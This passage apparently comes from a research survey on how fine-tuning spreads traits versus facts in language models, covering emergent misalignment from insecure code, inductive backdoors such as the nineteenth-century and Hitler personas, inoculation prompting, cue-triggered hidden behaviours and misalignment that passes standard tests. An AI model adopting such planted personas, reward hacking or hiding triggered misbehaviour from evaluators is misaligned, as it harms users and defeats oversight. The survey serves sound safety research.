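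On this account, a model's opinion of reward hacking and the traits it associates with reward hacking have to be changed separately. The documents contained thousands of favourable opinions, which the model learned to express in many contexts. When reinforcement learning made cheating more likely, the traits that came with it still depended on the older association. Similarly, in the study by Slocum and colleagues, the false law of gravity had not replaced the true one.

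Testing a model's current behaviour can mislead as much as asking for its opinion. Qwen never discouraged a friendship before it was trained in the duck's voice, although the documents had already prepared it to do so. Hahm and colleagues could prevent the habit by first training the model against it, but only because they knew which habit to look for.

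## Old bird names: narrow examples that change general behaviour

A model can also take on a character that no document describes. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 208 short exchanges. In each, the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. When asked how many states the US has, it said 38, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

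The training examples are answers to a factual question, and none of them mentions states, inventions or dates. Yet the model picked up a loose persona, not just the old names or a habit of using old names for birds. Betley and colleagues use "persona" for any set of behaviours and characters that share the assumption that it is the nineteenth century. The two answers above don't quite fit a single year, since the US had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already decades old.

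This experiment resembles the City 50337 experiment in that a single unstated value explains all the training examples. But the distances tied that value to a code name, whereas the bird names involve no code name. They are evidence about the speaker, and the assistant is the speaker in every conversation. This may explain part of the apparent difference between facts and traits, since an inference about the assistant can affect any answer, while an inference about City 50337 can affect only a few.

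### Why the change did not stop at birds

Betley and colleagues explain the result by comparing three personas that the model could have after training. The first is the modern assistant it started with. The second belongs to the nineteenth century whatever the subject, and the third does so only when someone asks about birds. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of any two of them after the training data D:

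P(old | D) / P(modern | D) = [P(D | old) / P(D | modern)] × [P(old) / P(modern)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nineteenth-century speaker answers with an archaic name 50% of the time and a modern assistant 1% of the time. Each training example with an archaic name then multiplies the odds of the nineteenth-century speaker over the modern assistant by 50, and ten examples multiply them by about 10¹⁷. The nineteenth-century speaker becomes the more probable of the two even if the modern assistant was far more probable at the start.

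The birds-only persona predicts the data as well as the nineteenth-century persona, so the examples don't change their relative probability. The birds-only persona would also be easy to learn, because all the training prompts asked the same thing. The explanation therefore depends on which persona was more probable before fine-tuning. Pre-training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who are modern except when discussing birds. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 208 examples probably changes the model too little to create such a persona from scratch.

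Some indirect evidence for this preference comes from Edward Turner and colleagues, who had trained models on malicious medical advice. They found that a model that was harmful only about medicine needed larger weight changes than a generally harmful one to fit the examples equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest the same test for the bird names. They present their account as an explanation after the fact and offer no general theory of which datasets will have such effects.

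The account could be tested by adding modern answers to other questions to the training set. The old persona would be unlikely to give those answers, but a persona that is old-fashioned only about birds would give them normally, so the change should stay closer to birds. Slocum and colleagues used web text in much this way to keep their model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

### Dishes, cities and a favourite composer

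In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food. A model that had only learned which dishes to list should have shown the opposite, so this is evidence that the change was broader than the examples.

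The effect also occurs with data unrelated to food or birds. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another dataset gave the assistant 90 attributes that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each attribute is harmless and fits many other people, just as each distance from City 50337 fits many cities, but together they identify Hitler. After training, the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

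The researchers ran all these experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated some on several open models, so the effect is not limited to one company's model.

### Insecure code and wrong trivia

The best-known example of such spread is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security holes into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to many questions unrelated to programming. Of the datasets they compared, only the insecure code and a set of numbers with sinister associations had this effect. They later repeated the training on base models, which have had no assistant training, and varied only the labels in the dialogue. With the labels "User" and "Assistant", the probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2% after training on insecure code and 2.6% after secure code. With "User_1" and "User_2", the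 figures were 5.6% and 1.6%.

The labels made a tenfold difference with the same insecure code. This supports the idea that the model learns a trait of a particular speaker, and that the trait appears widely when that speaker is the assistant. It also agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that habits trained in settings close to the default assistant persona spread more widely.

Training on wrong answers to factual questions can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. The models' average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it only to 0.39. These scores count only the worst of ten replies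 to each of 320 prompts written to provoke abuse, stereotypes or bad advice, so 0.71 is a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison with 0.07 is still fair because the original models were tested the same way.

A wrong answer could mean that the world is different or that the speaker is unreliable, which may be why these models did not simply learn 800 false facts. Wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions have little in common except the speaker, so a change in the speaker is the simpler way to predict them all. The documents about cakes baked at 450°F, by contrast, all supported the same claim. No experiment has compared the two kinds of training directly, but the contrast fits the explanation of the bird names.

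Further training on the correct answers to the same questions reduced the harm, though how much it helped varied with model size. For the full GPT-4.1, the harm fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the average across all three sizes was still 0.43.

Harmful fine-tuning may do more than give the assistant a new character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also weakens a model's ability to keep different personas apart. The paper allows for both changes at once.

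### Models that describe their own habits

*Tell me about yourself* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned only on examples of a behaviour could often describe it when asked, for instance by saying that the code they write is insecure. These models went from behaviour to description, the reverse of a model that is trained on the statement "Pangolin answers in German" and then replies in German.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of its set-ups on open models. One model learned to prefer risky bets, and another learned to write insecure code. The rest learned a game of getting the user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The test questions included "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "What word do you want the user to say?"

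The researchers first restricted LoRA to one layer and a single direction, the smallest change the method allows. They then replaced it with a steering vector, either extracted from the LoRA changes or trained directly. The table shows how often each model described its habit correctly:

| Habit | LoRA in one layer | Extracted vector | Directly trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky bets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
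| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

So one vector was enough to produce nearly all of the self-description, as it was for much of what Gemma inferred about hidden cities and functions. The vectors for different habits had almost nothing in common. In a test on one model, vectors for risky bets gave correct descriptions of insecure code at most 22% of the time, and vectors for insecure code gave correct descriptions of risky bets at most 11% of the time.

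A model could produce these results without observing itself. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could make a model choose risky bets and also say "risk" when asked for its preference. If the description and the behaviour are two effects of the same change, that would explain why models can report a trained habit but, as Blandfort and Pawar found, are poor at predicting their behaviour in general.

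Training can also affect a model's self-description and its behaviour differently. Across the 15 models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79. But after the trivia models were trained on the correct answers, their self-ratings averaged only 0.14 while their measured harmfulness stayed at 0.43, a gap that came from the smaller models.

### Naming the cue

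Models are much worse at describing their own habits when those habits appear only after a narrow cue, like the trigger that Gemma could not report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, call this ability "severely limited" in such cases. They suggest that asking a model a general question about itself leads it to repeat stock claims about being helpful and harmless.

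Their remedy is a small LoRA add-on, trained separately for each model on questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Training moves the model's activations while it answers towards those it has when reading its own fine-tuning data. With the add-on, all seven models with a hidden behaviour described it at least some of the time. One of them had learned to reply in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. The result resembles that of the capitals experiment, where changing the model's internal state made a stored fact retrievable.

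For the French habit, however, a correct report had to say only that the model switches to French, not name the string that triggers it. Naming the string is probably harder, because it was always in the user's prompt and training never required the model to predict it. The same was true of Daphne Barrington's name, which models could not recall from her film. If the comparison holds, training examples that put the French reply before the string should help, as reversed sentences helped with the celebrities.

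That would mean at least one part of a conditional trait, the link between cue and behaviour, has the same directional limit as a fact. A habit without a cue, such as the preference for risky bets, has no such link to reverse.

### Forecasting how far a trait will spread

Some of the spread follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared in answers about others. The two rates lay close to a line of the form

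Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the trained subject would correspond to 10%, 31% and 61% on the new one.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along its line, so these changes reduced the spread of a trait mainly by making the model learn it less well. Lines fitted without one model predicted that model's results very well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 between extreme sports and medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66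 for the other models.

The choice of layers to train made a larger difference. After training on medical advice, the slope for unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training only the last layers could therefore teach a model to give unsafe medical advice with less spread to other subjects. Shi's experiments suggested something similar for facts, since a citizenship stored near the output was hard to use in further reasoning. But the choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one.

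The subjects in this study are fairly similar, because all the questions ask for advice or information. We can't use its lines to predict that training a model on old bird names will change the number of American states it gives.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked at spread from one trait to another. They trained or prompted three models to show each of 24 traits and scored the effect on all the others. On average, the untrained traits moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. The table shows how well several forecasts ranked the side effects of fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

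| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts about itself | 0.23 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The last row shows that side effects are often asymmetric. Training a model to be spiteful, for example, changed its style of reasoning far more than training on that style changed its spitefulness. Training on some harmless traits had unwelcome effects in all three models. Training for cooperation, for instance, made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pair of traits.

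Trained behaviour also spreads less to prompts that are unlike the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less "evil" the further a test prompt was from the training prompts, as measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over twelve settings. A trait that seems general may therefore still be strongest near its training examples, just as a fact is easiest to retrieve in its trained wording.

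The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model has already learned, which can change during pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Their ability to infer hidden cities and functions also varied. The paper conjectures that the representations needed for both kinds of transfer can suddenly break or recover. If so, inferred facts and spreading traits both depend on pre-training.

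### Favourite teams and politics

Fine-tuning does not always produce the persona that the training examples suggest. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and tested this with nine questions registered in advance, each answered with a number from 0 to 9.

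Both copies' answers differed from the original model's, but mostly in the same way. Both copies more strongly supported gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one. Their answers were also much less consistent than the original's. The original model was almost certain to rate its support for gay marriage at 9, while both copies occasionally rated it 1. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain that rating, one reply was "My response should have been a 9".

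The explanation of the bird names seems to predict a different result, since a Southern fan is more likely than a fan in general to name 99 Southern teams. But both datasets also trained the model to state preferences, which it normally denies having, and Terry suggests that this shared training may explain much of the change. The training may also have made the copies less coherent, in which case some of the new opinions are noise. A third copy trained on teams from all over the country would help separate these possibilities, because it would learn to have favourites without learning to favour a region.

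## Reckless advice and goblins: traits that stay with their training context

Training on the old bird names changed how the assistant behaved in unrelated conversations, and nothing in the training data indicated that the change should apply only to birds. When the data does link a trait to a particular setting, sometimes through just one sentence in the system prompt, the trait can stay mostly within that setting.

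### Requesting the trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations too. The researchers repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that prompt, the new model almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish but not in capitals.

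They call this inoculation prompting and use it mainly against emergent misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil, it still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same prompt worked for a reward-hacking dataset. It even worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also made the model misaligned.

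Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. If training could adjust a token's logit directly, one step would raise it by

η (1 − p)

where η is the step size and p is the probability the model already gives to the token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the prompt and 95% with it. The prompt then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99η to 0.05η. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

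A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to answer in German when the system prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. The researchers then trained it on German answers with only the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same German training made it answer in German as Bob too. The Alice prompt limited the spread of German only after the model had learned to associate Alice with German.

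Riché and Warncke (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The model may learn the trait fully but tie it to the prompt, which they call conditionalization. They found that rewording the prompt from example to example weakened this tie, and both wanted and unwanted traits then transferred better.

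Both effects probably contribute. The placebo prompt in *Inoculation Prompting*, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of the flawed code, did not prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts requesting the trait protected models better than placebo prompts did. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. An arbitrary cue can't explain all of this protection. But Tan and colleagues could bring out the misalignment with related system prompts, including one about writing secure code, so the models had learned more than their ordinary answers showed.

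Suppressing a trait also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models inoculated against confirming false claims rarely corrected them.

### Clean results on standard tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: inoculation, mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, and adding a round of harmless training afterwards. All three made models look well behaved on the usual test questions. The researchers then changed the questions or the system prompt to resemble the training data.

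For one experiment, they wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. After training on a set with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the same questions had a maritime theme, it sometimes did. The table shows this result and three others, with the share of misaligned answers in each kind of test:

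| Training | Model | Standard test | Test resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Almost 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

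The fish recipes closely resemble the test suggested for the bird names. The safe recipes serve the same purpose as the modern answers in that test, and they favour an assistant that is harmful only when fish is involved.

The effects in the other rows vary greatly in strength. In GPT-4o, later training on ordinary chats left very little misalignment, even in the coding context. In the last row, GPT-4o showed almost none of the effect found in GPT-4.1.

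Inoculation gave the most extreme result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the 90 harmless attributes that together identify Hitler, using a general instruction about role-play as the inoculation prompt. In seven of ten runs, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in at most 1% of replies without a system prompt, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. Some prompts that shared only a few words with it also brought the persona back, as did some with the opposite meaning. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to that one brought the persona back.

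The prompt's meaning seems to matter more during training, when it limits what the model learns, and shared words matter more when a later prompt brings the trait back. The effect of shared words resembles the result of the capitals experiment, in which a request worked if it ended in the same words as the training sentence.

Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts the model's behaviour everywhere, and shifts it further in contexts that resemble the examples. The remedies mainly remove the general shift. GPT-4o trained on insecure code without any remedy fits this proposal. Its rate of misaligned answers rises from 20% to 65% when the prompt suggests coding.

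It is less clear how much this matters for commercial models. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models, but with reinforcement learning, in which a model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, in models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6% after learning from its own. Adding written reasoning to the training data reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that reduction may come from the format. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

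### Reckless advice under six kinds of prompt

A single test without a system prompt can miss leakage that appears under other prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures leakage over six families of prompts, none of which requests the unwanted trait. In one set-up, OLMo 2 32B learned to give reckless financial advice full of technical terms. The aim was for the model to keep using technical terms without giving reckless advice.

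One family had no system prompt at all. The others used prompts that

- had the same sentence structure as the training prompt
- rejected reckless advice
- shared a word with the training prompt but concerned another subject, such as driving lessons
- described a related setting, such as a bank
- had nothing to do with finance

A language model scored the harmfulness of each answer, with 0 for safe, 50 for borderline and 100 for clearly harmful. The figures below are average scores, so a score of 79.1 doesn't mean that 79.1% of answers were reckless.

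| Training | Standard assistant prompt | Average over the six families |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt on every example | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Inoculation prompt on the reckless examples only | 17.4 | 28.6 |
| Prudent examples only, without inoculation | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The original model scored 8.0 under the standard prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning, with 5% prudent examples, raised this to 89.9, and inoculating every example lowered it only to 76.7. This result is compatible with inoculation's success with insecure code, which was measured differently. Tan and colleagues' models also kept writing insecure code without the prompt, and only their behaviour on other subjects improved. Inoculation also reduced OLMo's rate of harmful answers to general questions, from 76.0% after ordinary fine-tuning to 28.5%, though these rates exclude the many incoherent answers.

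The middle row shows what Dymkiewicz and colleagues call stratified inoculation. They repeated the prudent 5% of the examples until these filled a quarter of the training set, pairing the repetitions with widely varied prompts that did not request recklessness. The reckless examples kept the inoculation prompt. The model could therefore learn that recklessness appeared with only one prompt, while the technical terms appeared with all of them.

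Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but left the inoculation prompt on all of them, leakage averaged over six set-ups was higher than with the varied prompts. Since the examples and their frequencies were identical, this is causal evidence that the pairing of examples with prompts affects how far a trait spreads. One drawback of the method is that OLMo used somewhat fewer technical terms. Leakage was highest under prompts with the same structure as the training prompt.

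### Goblins and the default assistant

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins stayed mostly with its cue, OpenAI's Nerdy personality, but also spread to other modes. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, so a Nerdy response contained on average nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response in the other modes. The habit reached those modes partly through a feedback loop in training, so its spread is weak evidence of how far a single round of fine-tuning spreads a trait.

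Zhao and colleagues studied single rounds of training under controlled conditions. They taught two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, reason briefly, praise a user's solution or reward hack. For each behaviour, they trained 15 copies of each model on the same examples, each with a different system prompt, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The roles in the prompts ranged from a helpful assistant or a secretary to an artificial being made by alchemy.

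The proposed explanation, the Persona Hierarchy Model, is that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt, and each prompt adds its own local persona. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, whereas training under a distant prompt mostly changes the local persona.

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse only partly overrode this new default. The model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

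To measure how far a prompt s is from the default, they ran the original model on 10,000 web texts under that prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. This gives a vector μ(s) for each layer. The distance is

d(s) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

where the default means no added system prompt. They compared this distance, measured before fine-tuning, with narrowness, the gap between scores under the training prompt and under other prompts. For brief reasoning, they used the percentage by which answers were shorter under the training prompt than under the others.

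Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed more narrowly tied to those prompts. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These correlations are substantial, but each behaviour contributes only 15 points per model, and roughly half to two thirds of the variation remains unexplained. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. A few of the available prompts also requested one of the behaviours, such as brief reasoning, so any narrowness under those prompts could come from inoculation instead of distance.

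Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt each habit depended on. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations in one layer with the original model's, either at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn or at the assistant header. The header is a short run of tokens that opens every assistant reply, whatever the system prompt. Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the header. For example, replacing the header activations in layer 16 of a broadly reward-hacking model lowered its rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

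These replacements are interventions, so they show that the activations at those places help produce the habit. They are weaker evidence that the header carries a default persona, because the header comes after the system prompt and the model can copy information from the prompt into it.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

In another set of experiments, the researchers changed the distance before teaching the behaviour. They first trained a model without a system prompt, then trained it again under one of three other prompts. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because the first stage had already spread goblins everywhere. A first stage on goblins also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4, which is harder to explain that way.

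The better test used a first stage that taught none of the four behaviours. Under a prompt for a playful, nerdy mentor, the model learned to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would without a system prompt. This brought the mentor close to the default. As a comparison, the researchers instead trained the mentor to respond like other personas. The table shows the narrowness of behaviours that the model later learned under the mentor prompt:

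| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor responds like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor responds like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

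Narrowness fell most when the mentor became most like the default. It also fell in all nine combinations of three prompts and three behaviours that the researchers aligned with the default. But the narrowness of the goblin trait fell by only 17%, even though the mentor's distance from the default fell by 94%. In another control, the first stage made one unrelated persona resemble another and left the mentor's distance almost unchanged, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9. Some of the change evidently comes from extra training of any kind.

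The intervention also has a simpler interpretation. A model that answers the same way with and without the mentor prompt may have learned to ignore the prompt. If so, the prompt can't serve as a cue, and the distance would also be small. On this reading, a trait stays with its cue to the extent that the cue changes the model's internal state, and the idea of a shared persona adds little. Making the mentor resemble an angel partly addresses this problem, since the model still has to respond to the prompt, but it also brought the mentor closer to the default.

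Zhao and colleagues could also make a broad habit narrow. They added a term to the loss that penalises any change in the model's answers when there is no system prompt:

loss = L_task + KL(original model, no prompt ‖ trained model, no prompt)

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Qwen learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt. With the KL penalty, it reward hacked in 74.2% of answers under that prompt and 10.7% under the others. Narrowness, the difference between these two rates, rose from −0.5 points to 63.5. The penalty applied to only one context, but reward hacking also became rarer under prompts for a noir detective or a programmer.

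Without such a penalty, an unusual cue often isn't enough to keep a trait tied to its training context. After Llama learned to give risky financial advice with a string of digits in the system prompt, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the digits and 48.8% without them. With the penalty, the rate without the digits was 3.3%. Training may not lead a model to use a cue that is present in every example, since ignoring the cue fits the data just as well. Ordinary conversations led Sutradhar and Roger's model to use the tag for false claims by showing it how to answer when the tag was absent.

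### Traits across settings and subjects

These experiments are too narrow to support a general theory of fine-tuning. The two models are small by current standards, every context was a fixed system prompt, and none of the four behaviours was factual knowledge. The experiments don't show whether a model that learned facts about Daphne Barrington under the mentor prompt would fail to recall them under another prompt.

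Traits can stay tied to their training context, and facts can spread beyond it. The narrowness for the goblin examples was 16.6 points under the helpful-assistant prompt and 61.9 under the mentor prompt. Slocum and colleagues taught models false facts that the models used without the tag that had marked them in training. A comparison between one trait and one fact could therefore find that either spreads more, depending on the cues and the other training data.

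However, the traits were usually confined in a different way from the facts. The capitals stayed tied to the wording of the request, while a trait could spread to new subjects as long as its cue was present. For example, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes also gave harmful advice about money, but only when the question mentioned the sea.

A trait can also be tied to the wording of a request. In another of Dymkiewicz and colleagues' set-ups, Qwen 2.5 7B learned to write French in capital letters under one prompt and in ordinary letters under many others. Afterwards, the capitals prompt from training produced text with an average of 90.6% capital letters. Other requests for capitals produced an average of 14.0%, although the model could presumably follow such requests before training.

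## Scoring facts and traits on equal terms

Researchers usually score a fact by looking for one exact answer, such as "Daphne Barrington" for the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They score a trait, such as flattery, by asking a judge, often another language model, whether a reply shows it, and thousands of different replies can count. Some of the contrast between facts and traits could therefore come from this difference in scoring.

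### Ten bits and one bit

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one name among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a yes-or-no trait takes 1 bit. Suppose that training supplies 3 bits of evidence in both cases, which multiplies the odds of the right outcome, p / (1 − p), by 2³ = 8:

| Test | Bits needed | Before training | After training |
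|---|---|---|---|
| One name among 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| One name among four | 2 | 25% | 73% |
| Yes-or-no trait | 1 | 50% | 89% |

The trait would appear in 89 of 100 replies instead of 50, but over 100 questions with 1,000 possible names, there is a 45% chance that the model would never give the right one. Many tests also count only the model's most probable answer, so a name that rises from 500th place to second still scores zero.

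The narrowness measure subtracts percentages, which causes a similar problem. Suppose removing a training cue divides the odds by ten for both a fact and a trait. The fact might fall from 8% to 0.9%, and the trait from 90% to 47%. The trait would then look about six times as narrow, because it fell 43 points and the fact fell 7, although the cue had the same effect on the odds.

Some traits also start from a tiny probability. For example, an assistant hardly ever mentions goblins before training. But the model can apply one habit to every prompt, whereas it has to learn each fact separately. Learning the capitals of 1,000 invented countries takes nearly 10,000 bits if any of 1,000 cities could be the capital of any country.

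But exact scoring can't explain the reversal curse. Three bits of evidence would have made the right name about eight times as probable, but Berglund and colleagues found it no more probable than a random one.

### Choosing from four names

Models do much better on multiple-choice questions, which reduce the number of possible answers. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the two one-way groups of fictional celebrities. It tested each question both in open form and with four options. It scored open answers by how many of the expected words they contained. Guessing among four options gives 25%. The table shows the range across the six models.

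| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Gives the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Gives the description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Gives the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Gives the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

A more sensitive test can't fully explain these results. It seems to explain the second row, and 3 bits of evidence would produce similar numbers, but it doesn't explain the third. There, models that could name Uriah Hawthorne when asked openly who composed *Abyssal Melodies* did little better than chance when his name was one of four options, which wouldn't happen if the test were merely easier.

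Lin and colleagues suggest that models start from the names in a question and recall what they know about each. After name-first training, a model can go from "Daphne Barrington" to her film and see that it matches, but it can't recall anything useful from "Uriah Hawthorne" after description-first training. When the researchers told models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another option, had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The pattern was similar in two models with 70 billion parameters, and training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not remove it.

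So the multiple-choice question changes the task as well as the number of possible answers. It lets the model use the fact in the direction it learned, much as listing the five codes did in the City 50337 experiment.

The same explanation may apply to current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct open-ended questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. They conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But a model given the right name among the options can also start from that name and use the direct association, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reverse is stored. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap on open-ended questions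 shrank from 9 points to 2, perhaps partly because it could generate candidates and check them in the same way.

### Recognition before recall

Recall means producing an answer, and recognition means judging whether a given answer is right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured both during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten wordings of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models for the cure and also asked whether a proposed cure, sometimes correct and sometimes not, was right. The recognition score was the average of the accuracy on correct cures and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

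In all eight models, recognition developed before recall. For a time, a model could recognise correct answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, but the loss curve did not show the gap because it fell smoothly throughout. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A researcher who tests only recall could therefore conclude that a model has learned nothing, or has forgotten everything, when it can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

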